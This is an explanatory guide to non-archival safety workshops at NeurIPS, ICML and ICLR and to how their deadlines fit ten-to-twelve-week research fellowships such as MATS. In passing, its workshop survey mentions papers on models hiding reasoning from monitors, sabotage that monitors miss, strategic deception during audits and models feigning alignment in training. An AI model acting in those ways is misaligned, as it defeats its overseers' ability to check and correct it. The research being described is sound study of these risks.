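# Non-archival safety workshops at machine learning conferences as outlets for short research projects

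## What is a non-archival workshop, and why would a short safety project use one?

A non-archival workshop is a one-day meeting alongside a research conference, where people present short papers that the conference does not formally publish. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, hold dozens of them a year. Some take papers on AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of these papers come from fellows, newcomers whom a program pays to do full-time research under a mentor for ten to twelve weeks. At the end, a fellow has a result, usually a modest one, and needs somewhere to submit it.

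The best-known general conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each meets once a year and has a main track, to which authors submit full-length papers by a fixed deadline. Other researchers review the papers, and the conference publishes the ones it accepts in its proceedings, the permanent collection that later authors cite.

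Machine learning has journals, but its researchers mostly treat a main-track conference paper as the finished publication, where a biologist or an economist would expect a journal article. The usual explanation is that conferences are faster. A journal editor can send a manuscript back for revision two or three times with no deadline for a decision, while conference organisers must decide on every paper before a fixed date. Speed matters a good deal in this field because a finding about last year's model may interest nobody next year.

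Workshops run alongside a conference's main track. A group of researchers proposes a theme, and if the conference's workshop chairs approve it, the group invites the speakers, writes a call for papers, finds reviewers and chooses what to show. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (by the NeurIPS chairs, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) sets the format at one in-person day of seven to nine hours. The conference meets in three cities this year, with two workshop days in each. Paris and Atlanta can each take 9 to 13 workshops a day and Sydney considerably more, so there is room for more than fifty.

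A venue is archival if acceptance there counts as formal publication. A conference's main track is archival, so once a paper appears in the proceedings, its authors normally cannot publish it again elsewhere. A non-archival venue presents a paper and may post it online, but this does not count as formal publication, so the authors can still take the work to an archival venue later, subject to that venue's rules on earlier versions. The term does not refer to storage, and a non-archival paper can stay on a public website for decades.

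Under the 2026 NeurIPS rule, all workshop papers are non-archival and stay out of the proceedings. Any workshop that takes papers must collect them through OpenReview, the website most machine learning venues use to take submissions, run reviews and display accepted papers. Zamzmi and colleagues let each workshop decide whether to make its accepted papers public, there or on another platform, and ask only that the organisers tell authors what they will do. Acceptance therefore doesn't guarantee a public copy. ICML's call for workshops has no rule on archival status, so an author has to check the call for the specific workshop.

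The chairs say the workshops are for informal discussion of work in progress and of where a subfield should go next, and for bringing people with a common interest together often and closely enough to form a community. ICML's organisers describe their workshops similarly, as a forum for emerging questions, with topics that lean further towards new ideas and open problems than the main conference does. These ran on 10 and 11 July 2026, after the main conference.

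NeurIPS workshops are meant for work in progress. They should not include papers that have already appeared at another machine learning conference or work from that year's NeurIPS main track. Zamzmi and colleagues want organisers to explain in their proposals how they will discourage people from presenting finished work. Projects are meant to go to a workshop first and to the main track later, if at all.

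### Two traditions

In computational linguistics, however, workshops are archival by default. The field studies human language with computers and overlaps heavily with research on language models. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has a single call for workshops at five of the field's conferences in 2027. Under that call, which appears in NAACL's *Workshop Proposals*, organisers must produce proceedings, and if they deliver them late, their workshop is left out of the unified proceedings and the author indexes. They also cannot publish anything that has appeared, or will appear, elsewhere. The Natural Legal Language Processing (NLLP) workshop at one of the field's 2026 conferences is typical. According to NLLP's *CfP* (its call for papers), the workshop invites original, unpublished research and publishes its proceedings in the ACL Anthology, the field's free online library.

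ACL workshops normally publish proceedings, but they may also take non-archival submissions of unfinished work for presentation only. For example, one workshop on argument mining (extracting arguments from text by computer) accepts long and short papers as archival submissions, and extended abstracts and PhD proposals as non-archival ones (ELRA, 2025).

NeurIPS and ACL workshops have long differed. NeurIPS workshops developed around invited talks and panels, with a few short contributed papers that the organisers often read themselves, while ACL workshops developed as small conferences, where reviewed submissions filled most of the day. People who prefer the NeurIPS approach argue, reasonably, that if a workshop paper counts as a publication, authors will save their best work for the main track and the workshop will get the papers the main track rejected. The argument for the ACL approach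 is simply that the author gets a publication.

NeurIPS workshops have moved towards giving contributed work more time, or at least the chairs are pushing for this. Zamzmi and colleagues list too many invited speakers, sometimes a dozen or more, among the common faults of past proposals, and they encourage organisers to give more of the day to contributed talks, posters and open discussion. ICML's organisers also want contributed content and a significant share of time for posters and panels. This helps unknown authors with short papers, because a workshop filled with talks by famous people leaves little room for a fellow's poster.

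A fellow with a paper about language models could plausibly submit it to either kind of workshop. An archival workshop would give them a citable publication now, but they couldn't publish the same paper again elsewhere. With a non-archival workshop, they would have no formal publication yet but could still expand the paper and publish it later. The better choice depends on whether anyone will keep working on the project, which depends on how fellowships are structured.

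### What a fellowship looks like

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), which runs in Berkeley and London, is a good model because it is large and publishes detailed information about its program. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the organisation planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 cohort. The winter 2024 cohort had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. MATS is also moving to three fellowships a year.

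The research period lasts ten to twelve weeks, depending on the cohort. The current one runs for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. The next runs for twelve, from 19 January to 10 April 2027. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a forty-hour week, a stipend of $1,600 a week, and a meeting of at least an hour a week with the mentor, who is an established researcher at a company, institute or university. A research manager on the MATS staff also checks in with most fellows weekly. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. The summer 2025 symposium had ten short talks and a poster session with every fellow's project, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*.

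Fellows have less time for research than the program's full length. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers mentor, mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before they are assigned projects in the second week. In a ten-week cohort, that leaves at most nine weeks for experiments, analysis and writing, and some of that time will go to work that fails. But a fellow who has made a poster for the symposium already has most of what a workshop presentation needs, and MATS says its research managers can help with conference submissions.

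After the main program, fellows can apply for a funded extension, which lasts six to twelve months at MATS. It typically starts about two weeks after the main program ends. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a review of the fellow's anonymized work from the main program, neither of which involves having a paper accepted. MATS says it has accepted roughly 80% of applicants in recent cohorts, and it reported in January 2026 that about 75% of all fellows continue. Because the extension is much longer than the main program, it makes up around 60% of the total time fellows spend at MATS.

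For three in four MATS fellows, the end of week ten or twelve is an interim point, and a short non-archival paper works as a progress report that doesn't prevent a later main-track submission. The Anthropic stream seems to be run on this assumption. MATS says that the stream's fellows frequently get funding and mentorship to complete their project after the program, and that this usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. For the remaining quarter, the workshop version may be the last, so the freedom to publish later is worth much less and the lack of a place in the proceedings is a real disadvantage.

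Other programs have a similar shape with different proportions:

- ERA, in Cambridge, runs for ten weeks from 18 January to 26 March 2027. It pairs fellows with mentors and offers its top fellows funded positions of six months or more afterwards, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. Its previous winter round, in the listing *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, lasted only eight weeks.
- LASR Labs, in London, runs for thirteen weeks from 11 January to 9 April 2027. Participants work in teams of three or four and spend the first week choosing among projects. In the other twelve, as LASR Labs describes the program, each team writes a paper and submits it as a preprint (a paper that its authors post online themselves), a workshop paper or a conference paper.
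- Pivotal, also in London, ran for nine weeks in summer 2026, with an extension of up to six months that Pivotal says about 90% of applicants in the previous cohort received. Its next round is a good deal longer: a post by Tobias H announces some 15 weeks of funded research from 18 January.

Two AI companies run longer programs. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) gives the first announced dates for OpenAI's program as 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, nearly five months. By the end, each fellow should have produced something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. ERA and Pivotal are also lengthening their rounds, so very short fellowships may be disappearing, though MATS still chose ten weeks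 for its newest cohort.

### The match on paper

A ten-week project seems well suited to a workshop as the NeurIPS chairs describe it. The project produces a small result, such as one successful experiment or a method that a fellow has tried on two models but not yet on ten. Main-track reviewers would ask for results on the other eight models, but workshop organisers have said in advance that they want work in progress.

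The fellowship's end date is harder to plan around. A fellow's stipend, desk and weekly hour with the mentor end on a fixed day unless the fellowship is extended. A workshop helps only if its deadline falls near that day, and conference organisers don't set their calendars around fellowships.

Many authors are new to AI safety research. MATS asks for no earlier experience in AI safety, and ERA has no formal requirement beyond being 18 or older. LASR Labs has taken undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked on safety. These entry rules don't show how many fellows arrive without a publication, and a physicist with a doctorate has probably published something. But for a good number of fellows, a workshop paper would be their first peer-reviewed research, which is a reason to want one even if it never appears in proceedings.

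NeurIPS bars people from submitting to a workshop if they organise it or have a personal conflict of interest with an organiser. Zamzmi and colleagues give the example of an organiser's PhD student or postdoc. The rule would presumably also cover a fellow whose mentor is an organiser. Safety is a small field, and the researchers who mentor fellows are the sort of people who organise safety workshops, so a fellow would do well to ask their mentor about this before choosing where to submit.

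## Which workshops take safety papers, and do they return each year?

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all have workshops in 2026 that take safety papers, so a fellow can usually find one that fits, though it often won't have existed a year earlier. Some workshops switch conferences between editions, some come back under another name, and some run only once.

### SoLaR

SoLaR, short for Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research, began at NeurIPS in December 2023 with twelve organisers. In *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)*, Anwar, Krueger and colleagues (2023) wanted researchers to address the risks of language models from the early stages of development, and they invited papers from philosophy, law and policy as well as technical work. There were six invited talks of about forty minutes and only three contributed talks, of five minutes each, so nearly all the papers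 were presented only in the ninety-minute poster session. The posters included a test of whether human personality questionnaires work on language models and a proposal for a new American regulator for general-purpose AI.

The second edition, at NeurIPS 2024, had much the same scope. SoLaR (2024) listed alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), interpretability (understanding how they work inside) and red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave), alongside bias, privacy and the effects of deployment. Papers from law, philosophy and policy now had a separate track with their own reviewers. This matters to a fellow working on governance, because a reviewer who expects experiments is unlikely to rate a paper about regulation highly.

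SoLaR then moved from NeurIPS to the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), a newer and more specialised meeting, for its third edition in Montreal in October 2025. SoLaR (2025) kept the two tracks and opened the non-technical one to experiments with human participants. The move brought the submission deadline forward from September to June, so a fellow planning around the previous year's date would have missed it by more than two months.

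SoLaR does not seem to have run in 2026. It's on neither the NeurIPS nor the ICML workshop list. COLM (2026) scheduled its workshops for 9 October, and a fourth SoLaR could be among them, but there is no sign of a call for papers. SoLaR's size is hard to judge because the 2024 and 2025 homepages have no figures for submissions or attendance.

Anyone looking for SoLaR at NeurIPS in 2025 might have found a different workshop with nearly the same name, Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models, which was listed in the Mexico City part of the conference (NeurIPS, 2025). None of its eighteen organisers were among SoLaR's original twelve, and it isn't on the 2026 list either.

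### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the computations inside a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. The field's first workshop at a major conference, held at ICML in July 2024, received more than 140 submissions. By comparison, *Workshops at ICLR 2025* (Sui, Alquier and colleagues) reports that the organisers of that conference's 40 workshops expected 3,685 submissions in total, or about 92 each. The interpretability organisers also welcomed negative results, software and datasets, which short projects often produce.

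Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the workshop's second edition, at NeurIPS 2025, attracted over 600 people. They planned the program for the third, at ICML 2026 in Seoul, around a dispute between "ambitious" and "pragmatic" researchers. Roughly, the ambitious camp wants a full account of how a network works, while the pragmatic camp accepts partial understanding if it helps with a practical problem.

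*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), the announcement for the Seoul workshop, invited work at any stage, including papers already accepted to ICML's main track and papers under review at NeurIPS. A fellow's ten-week project could therefore have been presented alongside a finished main-track paper. NeurIPS tells its own workshops to discourage finished work, so the same workshop series can have different rules depending on which conference hosts it.

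This is the most successful of the safety-related series, but its schedule is irregular. Seventeen months passed between the first and second editions, and seven between the second and third. NeurIPS has no workshop of that name in 2026.

Interpretability papers have other outlets. COLM 2026 has a workshop called Actionable Interpretability, which also ran in 2025 and whose organisers include Tal Haklay and Hadas Orgad. They want papers that use interpretability to improve a model's alignment or robustness, not only to explain what the model does. They also invite papers from researchers who doubt that the field should aim for this at all. A second COLM 2026 workshop, *Scientific Understanding of Foundation Models*, is for researchers who want to predict and explain how large models behave.

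### Agents, security and red-teaming

Agents in the Wild is the newest large series. It covers the safety and security of agents, AI systems that use outside tools to carry out tasks on their own. Song, Wang and colleagues (*Agents in the Wild*, 2026) presented the first edition, at ICLR in April 2026, as the first venue devoted to the subject, and reported 235 submissions and more than 800 expected attendees. The second edition followed at ICML in July, and the third is due at NeurIPS in Sydney in December.

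The organisers announced on 1 April that ICML had accepted the second edition, before the first had taken place at ICLR in the last week of that month. Three editions in a year therefore suggest that agents are a fashionable topic, but they are little evidence of whether the series will still be running in 2028.

ICLR also held a workshop called *Agentic AI in the Wild* in 2026, which is easy to confuse with *Agents in the Wild*. It covers uncertainty, reliability and hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, so a paper on agents being confidently wrong belongs there. A paper on agents acting beyond their permissions belongs at *Agents in the Wild*.

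*Foundations of Language Model Security* has also moved. It was held at EurIPS, a European machine learning conference, in December 2025, and a workshop with the same main title is on the NeurIPS list for Paris in 2026. The 2026 abstract lists three questions: how to define security formally, how to evaluate it reproducibly, and whether a secure system must always be less useful. The organisers want to get away from the cycle of new attacks and new defences. A fellow's red-teaming paper that reports another weakness in another model would probably do badly there unless it also explains why the weakness exists.

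NeurIPS 2024 hosted a workshop on red-teaming generative AI. AdvML-Frontiers, a related series on adversarial machine learning (the study of deliberate attacks on AI systems and defences against them), reached its third edition that year. *The 3rd New Frontiers* (2024) covered threats to models that handle images as well as text, along with defences, privacy and ethics. No workshop on the 2026 lists for NeurIPS and ICML has "red-teaming" or "adversarial" in its title.

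Safety papers have gone to workshops with broader names. ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) took 20 papers for short talks and 124 for posters, including RedBench, a dataset for red-teaming language models. It accepted work on core AI safety topics, such as whether monitoring systems detect sabotage, whether models can hide their reasoning from monitors, and how well audits hold up against a model that deceives strategically. It also accepted a paper on traffic forecasting, which is closer to the work on medical imaging or self-driving cars that a fellow might expect from the title.

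Biosecurity workshops may not return each year. NeurIPS hosted *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* in 2025, with Yoshua Bengio as its first speaker. The 2026 NeurIPS list has workshops on drug discovery and biomolecular design, but none with biosecurity in the title.

### Alignment

Workshops with "alignment" in the title mostly cover one particular version of the problem. Pluralistic alignment, for example, is about how an AI system should serve people who disagree about values. It had a workshop at NeurIPS in 2024 and another at ICML in 2026. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) also lists a workshop on Technical AI Governance Research. A fellow with a paper on models that pretend to be aligned during training would have to read the pluralistic alignment call closely before assuming the paper fits.

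The workshop on bidirectional alignment, the idea that people and AI systems adapt to each other, has changed more. It ran at ICLR in 2025 and at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in April 2026. NeurIPS 2026 has a workshop on a similar theme, Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems (Shen, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026). Its eight organisers include Bengio and Dawn Song, who also helped found Agents in the Wild.

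The Alignment Workshop is a series of standalone events run by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. It met in Seoul on 6 July 2026, just before ICML opened in the same city. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists earlier gatherings in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans, San Francisco and London. It's a good place to meet people, but it isn't on ICML's workshop list, so presenting there doesn't count as presenting at ICML.

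In 2022 NeurIPS had a general workshop called ML Safety, where almost any paper in the field would have been on topic. A proposal that broad would be hard to get accepted now, given how conferences choose their workshops.

### How conferences choose

Workshop organisers have to apply again for every edition. They submit a short proposal that covers the topic, schedule, speakers and each organiser's role. Conferences reject most of these proposals.

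| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |

The jump in the number of ICLR workshops in 2025 came mostly from a second workshop day, which doubled the space. Room space is the main limit on workshops at every conference, so a conference that moves to a smaller building can lose workshops even if nobody thought they were bad.

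NeurIPS (2026) recruited 353 reviewers and assigned at least two to each workshop proposal. The workshop chairs then made the decisions and tried to balance research areas, applications and theory. Proposals in popular areas are therefore harder to get accepted, and AI safety is becoming a popular area.

NeurIPS gives returning workshops no formal advantage; Zamzmi and colleagues write that belonging to a series "neither helps nor hinders". Returning organisers must report how many submissions, accepted papers and attendees they had last time, and should add some organisers who are new to the workshop. The chairs complain that past proposals relied too much on earlier popularity and had too few new ideas. They also ask every team "why now?", which is harder to answer for a workshop that has already run several times.

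NeurIPS caps teams at eight organisers and lets nobody join more than two proposals. SoLaR's original team of twelve would be too big today.

Long-running series have a harder time getting accepted at ICML. The chairs write in their call that a first or perhaps second edition is more likely to succeed than a long-running workshop, because they want to give new groups and themes a chance. They also give "AI Safety" as an example of a topic that interests many people but won't make a proposal stand out. They prefer "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts", which means how a model should represent uncertainty when its inputs differ from its training data. A workshop on a specific safety problem therefore probably has a better chance at ICML than one on safety in general.

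In 2026 the two ICML chairs, Gergely Neu and Courtney Paquette, did all the selecting themselves. One of them read each proposal and rejected those with problems such as unconfirmed speakers or an unclear division of work. About 70 remained, and the chairs believed all of them would have made great workshops. They grouped these by topic, compared them side by side and cut 26 more, partly on personal taste. At least 60 of the original proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and only a handful of those got in.

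Sometimes the chairs had to choose between another edition by the same organisers and a new group with the same topic, and they say they decided case by case. The Mechanistic Interpretability workshop may have got its third edition this way, despite the stated preference for newer themes. Much of what happens to safety workshops can be explained by the possibility that a new group will take over a topic, changing the workshop's name, organisers and reviewers.

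Taken literally, the NeurIPS rule gives a workshop poor odds of returning to the same conference. A workshop with an average chance would get back in about once in every four or five attempts, and two years running about once in twenty. Real series surely do better, because experienced organisers write better proposals. Organisers can also apply to several conferences a year, which is probably the main reason workshops move around so much.

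### The NeurIPS 2026 list, city by city

The official NeurIPS list has 48 workshops in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. NeurIPS warns readers not to trust informal lists online. All the workshops had to tell authors their decisions by 29 September, so the list is now useful mainly as a sample of what a large conference offers in one year. The right-hand column below is based on workshop titles and subtitles, so a fellow would need to read each call for papers before relying on the column.

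| City | Good fit for safety papers | Possible fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Agents in the Wild; Interpretability as a Science; Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems (for work on people and AI together) | Interpreting Agent Behavior; Trustworthy AI Evaluation; Who Verifies the Agents?; Attributing Model Behavior at Scale |
| Paris | Foundations of Language Model Security | Trustworthy AI for Good; Foundations of Agentic Systems Theory |
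| Atlanta | None as clear | Interpretability for Discovery; Can We Trust the Judge?; Evaluation of Interactive Agents; Child Safety in AI; Human-AI Coevolution |

Sydney is much stronger than the other two. The abstract for NeurIPS's *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild* is about new ways that agents can fail or be attacked, and the organisers want researchers from policy and security as well as AI. An evaluation of how an agent behaves when it has more access than it needs would suit the workshop well.

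Interpretability as a Science is the closest thing to a Mechanistic Interpretability workshop at this year's NeurIPS. *Interpretability as a Science* (Sridhar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) lists about fifty contributed papers. Their authors include Fazl Barez and Mor Geva, who both helped organise the first Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, and Hadas Orgad from Actionable Interpretability. So people in the field have found the new workshop despite its different name and organisers.

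Paris has one clear choice for security work, but some of the other workshops have titles that could mislead. ELLIS's *Foundations of LLM Post-Training in Changing Environments* (2026) describes a workshop on keeping a model useful as its tasks and data change. Its title could suggest a focus on safety because post-training is the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A safety paper might get in, but it would be at the edge of the workshop's subject. Another Paris workshop has "aligned" in its title but is about long-term memory for AI systems.

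Atlanta is the weakest option for a typical safety project. *Interpretability for Discovery* (Bai, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) is subtitled "Understanding and Discovering Novel Knowledge in AI Models", which suggests using interpretability to learn something new from a model. A paper on detecting deception could perhaps be made to fit. *Can We Trust the Judge?* looks better for fellows who build evaluations, since many of them use one language model to grade another and then have to show that the grades are meaningful.

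The split across cities is awkward for fellows, because NeurIPS allows each workshop at most an hour of remote presentation, and only for emergencies. Most of the workshops that suit fellows are in Sydney, but a fellow in London can take a train to Paris, and one in Berkeley can get to Atlanta without a visa problem or a day of flying.

### What a program can plan on

Workshops in computational linguistics are more dependable. BlackboxNLP, on interpreting language models, is in its ninth edition, at a conference in Budapest, according to ACL (2026). TrustNLP, on trustworthy language technology, reached its sixth in July 2026. BlackboxNLP accepts both archival and non-archival papers, according to its *Call for Papers* (2026). It is the safest choice for a program that wants to name one interpretability workshop a year ahead.

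Some workshop series at machine learning conferences last for years, but they don't always stay at one conference. The seventh Robot Learning Workshop was at ICLR in 2025, and the eighth is at NeurIPS in 2026.

Safety topics return more reliably than individual workshops do. A program can reasonably tell a new cohort that some conference will probably have an interpretability workshop and an agent safety workshop within the next year. It would be a mistake to promise them SoLaR, or to shape a project around one workshop's call for papers, because that workshop may not be taking papers when the project ends. A paper built around its result can go to a different workshop with a new introduction.

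Someone on the program's staff should also read each official list when it comes out. In 2026, the ICML list came out in spring and the NeurIPS list in July. Following the organisers helps too. Dawn Song is an organiser of Agents in the Wild, Dynamic Alignment and the 2025 workshop in Mexico City that sounded like SoLaR, so a fellow following her workshops would have heard about all three.

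## Do workshop deadlines fit a ten-to-twelve-week project?

Workshop deadlines suit a summer project much better than a winter one. A twelve-week project that starts on 1 June 2026 finishes on 24 August, five days before NeurIPS workshop papers are due. One that starts on 5 January finishes on 30 March, 25 days before ICML workshop papers are due, so the author has to keep working on the paper after the stipend stops. Autumn projects, which MATS has just begun to offer, fit worst.

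### The dates

Each of the three conferences suggests a date for workshop papers, and it falls roughly three to four months after its own main-track deadline.

| Conference | Main-track papers due | Workshop papers due (suggested) | Workshop decisions due | Workshop days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, Rio de Janeiro | 24 September 2025 | 30 January 2026 | 1 March 2026 | 26–27 April 2026 |
| ICML 2026, Seoul | 28 January 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | 10–11 July 2026 |
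| NeurIPS 2026, Sydney, Paris and Atlanta | 6 May 2026 | 29 August 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 11–12 December 2026 (Sydney), 12–13 December 2026 (Paris and Atlanta) |
| ICLR 2027, San Francisco | 25 September 2026 | 1 February 2027 | 26 February 2027 | 29–30 April 2027 |
| ICML 2027, Rio de Janeiro | 22 January 2027 | Not yet announced | Not yet announced | 5–6 August 2027 |

The NeurIPS row comes from NeurIPS's list of dates, which confirms 6 May as the main-track deadline. ICLR and ICML publish similar lists. The 2027 conference dates are in ICLR's calls for workshops and papers and on ICML's home page.

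Deadlines are nearly always "anywhere on Earth", which means the end of the day in the last time zone to reach midnight (UTC−12). In August, an author in Berkeley has until 5 a.m. the next day, and one in London has until 1 p.m.

Workshop paper dates are only suggestions, and each workshop's organisers choose their own. Zamzmi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since every extra day for authors means one fewer for reviewers. But the NeurIPS decision date is firm. A workshop that misses it loses its free tickets, and the chairs may cancel the workshop if its organisers stop replying. A NeurIPS workshop that wants three and a half weeks for reviewing therefore can't take papers much after 4 September.

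### A summer project

In the calendar below, the first week is for choosing a project and the last two are for writing. Two weeks is an estimate for a short paper, and a fast writer with tidy results could manage with less.

| Week | Dates in 2026 | The fellow's work | What happens at NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–7 June | Try out projects and choose one | Workshop proposals due, 6 June |
| 2–5 | 8 June–5 July | Experiments | |
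| 6 | 6–12 July | Experiments, research plan | Organisers learn which workshops will run, 11 July |
| 7–9 | 13 July–2 August | Experiments, choice of workshop | Workshops publish their calls for papers |
| 10 | 3–9 August | **Last experiments** | |
| 11 | 10–16 August | Full draft to the mentor | |
| 12 | 17–23 August | Revision, poster, symposium | |
| After | 24–29 August | Final corrections | Workshop papers due, 29 August |

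That leaves nine weeks for experiments. A ten-week project starting on the same day would have seven and finish on 10 August, 19 days before the deadline.

The research plan is due just as NeurIPS tells organisers whether their workshops will run. Most calls for papers don't exist yet, so researchers can't sensibly name a target workshop in the plan. When the calls appear, four weeks of experiments still remain, which is enough time to add a comparison or a second model to suit a particular workshop.

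The hardest part of meeting a workshop deadline is stopping the experiments in week ten, because results tend to get interesting around then and an unfinished experiment feels like a reason to wait. Some workshops make stopping easier. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), the organisers welcomed papers with inconclusive results that were clear about their weaknesses, and said they would reject papers that played down serious limitations. A fellow with a half-answered question could submit a paper there without overstating the results.

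The deadline falls five days after the program ends, before a MATS extension would start around 7 September. Those five days are a poor time to write, because a fellow may be moving out of a flat or flying home. The paper should be ready by the last day of week twelve, with only small corrections left.

The 98 fellows in MATS's summer 2025 cohort had a ten-week research period that ended with a symposium on Friday 22 August. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) had announced on 13 July that papers for its NeurIPS edition were due on the same day as the symposium. On 21 August the organisers reminded everyone that they would not extend the deadline. It fell at five on Saturday morning in Berkeley, so an interpretability fellow there who presented a poster on Friday afternoon would have had only that night left to finish a paper.

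If the symposium closed the tenth week, that cohort began around 16 June, and the call for papers came out at the end of its fourth week. A fellow who wanted two weeks for writing had to stop experiments after week eight. The deadline still fit the program well, in that fellows could submit a result from it to a workshop without any unpaid work, but they had to start planning in mid-July.

### A winter project

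| Week | Dates in 2026 | The fellow's work | What happens at the conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–11 January | Try out projects and choose one | |
| 2 | 12–18 January | Experiments | |
| 3 | 19–25 January | Experiments | ICML main-track abstracts due, 23 January |
| 4 | 26 January–1 February | Experiments | ICML main-track papers due, 28 January; ICLR workshop papers due, 30 January |
| 5–9 | 2 February–8 March | Experiments, research plan | ICML workshop proposals due, 13 February |
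| 10 | 9–15 March | **Last experiments** | |
| 11 | 16–22 March | Full draft to the mentor | ICML organisers learn which workshops will run, 20 March |
| 12 | 23–29 March | Revision, poster, symposium | |
| After | From 30 March | Waiting, or more experiments | ICML publishes its workshop list, 6 April; workshop papers due, 24 April |

Two deadlines pass in the fourth week, before the project has produced anything. ICML also requires a full author list and a complete abstract by 23 January, with no extensions. A fellow who settled on a project about two weeks earlier could not truthfully write that abstract. The ICLR workshop deadlines are no easier to meet, and these workshops would suit only a fellow who arrived with a project well under way.

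The same was true in 2025. MATS ran a ten-week cohort of about 80 fellows from January to March that year, and the ICML main-track deadline was 30 January (Lacoste-Julien, 2024, *ICML 2025 Call for Papers*).

The ICML workshops are therefore the first realistic target. During the wait, a fellow who still has access to computing power can run the experiment that didn't fit, and the mentor has time to read a draft properly. If the fellow goes on to the MATS extension, paid work would resume around 13 April, 11 days before the suggested submission date. Without an extension, the fellow can either work unpaid or submit in late April what was ready in late March. The second option is respectable, and it's a good reason to stop experiments at the same point in the project as in summer, even though the deadline is further away.

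A winter fellow also finishes before the workshops are announced. Neu and Paquette published the ICML list on 6 April, a week after this project ends, so the fellow has to write the paper without knowing the page limit. Limits vary a lot. The Mechanistic Interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025 accepted short papers of up to four pages and long ones of up to nine, while one ICML workshop in 2026 accepted papers of two to eight pages. A four-page version with the extra material in an appendix would be the easiest to adapt.

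Workshop deadlines will fit winter projects less well in 2027. MATS's next winter cohort starts on 19 January, five days after ICML's abstract deadline and 13 days before ICLR workshop papers are due. ERA and LASR Labs start slightly earlier, but still too late for these deadlines, so all three programs will have to aim for the ICML workshops in August. ICML has not announced when workshop papers are due. If it leaves the same eleven weeks between the deadline and the event as in 2026, they will be due around 20 May, 40 days after the MATS cohort finishes.

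### An autumn project

MATS's current cohort began on 28 September 2026, three days after ICLR's main-track deadline, and ends on 4 December. On 29 November, at the end of the cohort's ninth week, ICLR will tell organisers which workshops it has accepted. It suggests 1 February as the submission deadline for workshop papers, which is more than eight weeks after the cohort ends, with the end-of-year holidays in between.

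ICML's main-track deadline, 22 January, comes first. Fellows who continue into the extension will have perhaps five weeks of paid work before then, so some could expand their projects into full papers and skip the workshop. Fellows who leave in December will have a long wait for the ICLR workshops, but the San Francisco location is convenient for anyone who has stayed in Berkeley.

### Are workshops really later?

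People who miss a conference's main-track deadline can still submit to its workshops months later. But a fellow could instead submit to another conference's main track, since the next deadline is never far away.

| Project ends | Next workshop date | Next main-track deadline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2026 | 24 April (ICML) | 6 May (NeurIPS) | Main track 12 days later |
| 24 August 2026 | 29 August (NeurIPS) | 25 September (ICLR) | Main track 27 days later |
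| 4 December 2026 | 1 February 2027 (ICLR) | 22 January 2027 (ICML) | Main track 10 days earlier |

The calendar alone is a weak reason to choose a workshop. After a winter project, authors have nearly two weeks longer to submit to the main track than to the workshop, and after a summer project they have almost four weeks longer.

The better reason to choose a workshop is the amount of work an ICLR paper needs. In its 2027 call for papers, ICLR warns first-time authors that a typical paper takes significantly more work than a course project, and advises anyone unsure whether they have done enough to keep working and submit the following year. For someone with nine weeks of results, four extra weeks will rarely be enough, and a weak submission has lasting consequences because ICLR keeps submissions public under the authors' names even if they are rejected or withdrawn. For a strong project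 with an experienced mentor, four weeks might well be enough, and submitting a workshop paper in August need not get in the way of submitting a fuller version in September.

Teams submitting to a main track also need to plan around its abstract deadline, which was 4 May 2026 for NeurIPS and 18 September for ICLR. ICLR doesn't allow new authors to be added after its abstract deadline, so a team should agree on authorship before the fellows leave.

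### How far the dates move

A program that assumes last year's deadlines still apply will get some of them badly wrong. The worst case among the safety workshops is SoLaR, which moved to COLM. Its 2024 deadline, 14 September, fell three weeks after a summer project like the one above would end. Its 2025 deadline, even after an extension, was 27 June, roughly the end of week two for that summer's MATS cohort.

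A conference can also change its deadlines. ICLR's author guidelines for 2027 at one point listed 11 September for abstracts and 16 September for papers. The call for papers now lists 18 September for abstracts and 25 September for papers, which gives nine more days to finish the paper. The extra time helps, but a fellow who had given up on meeting the 16 September deadline might never have heard about it.

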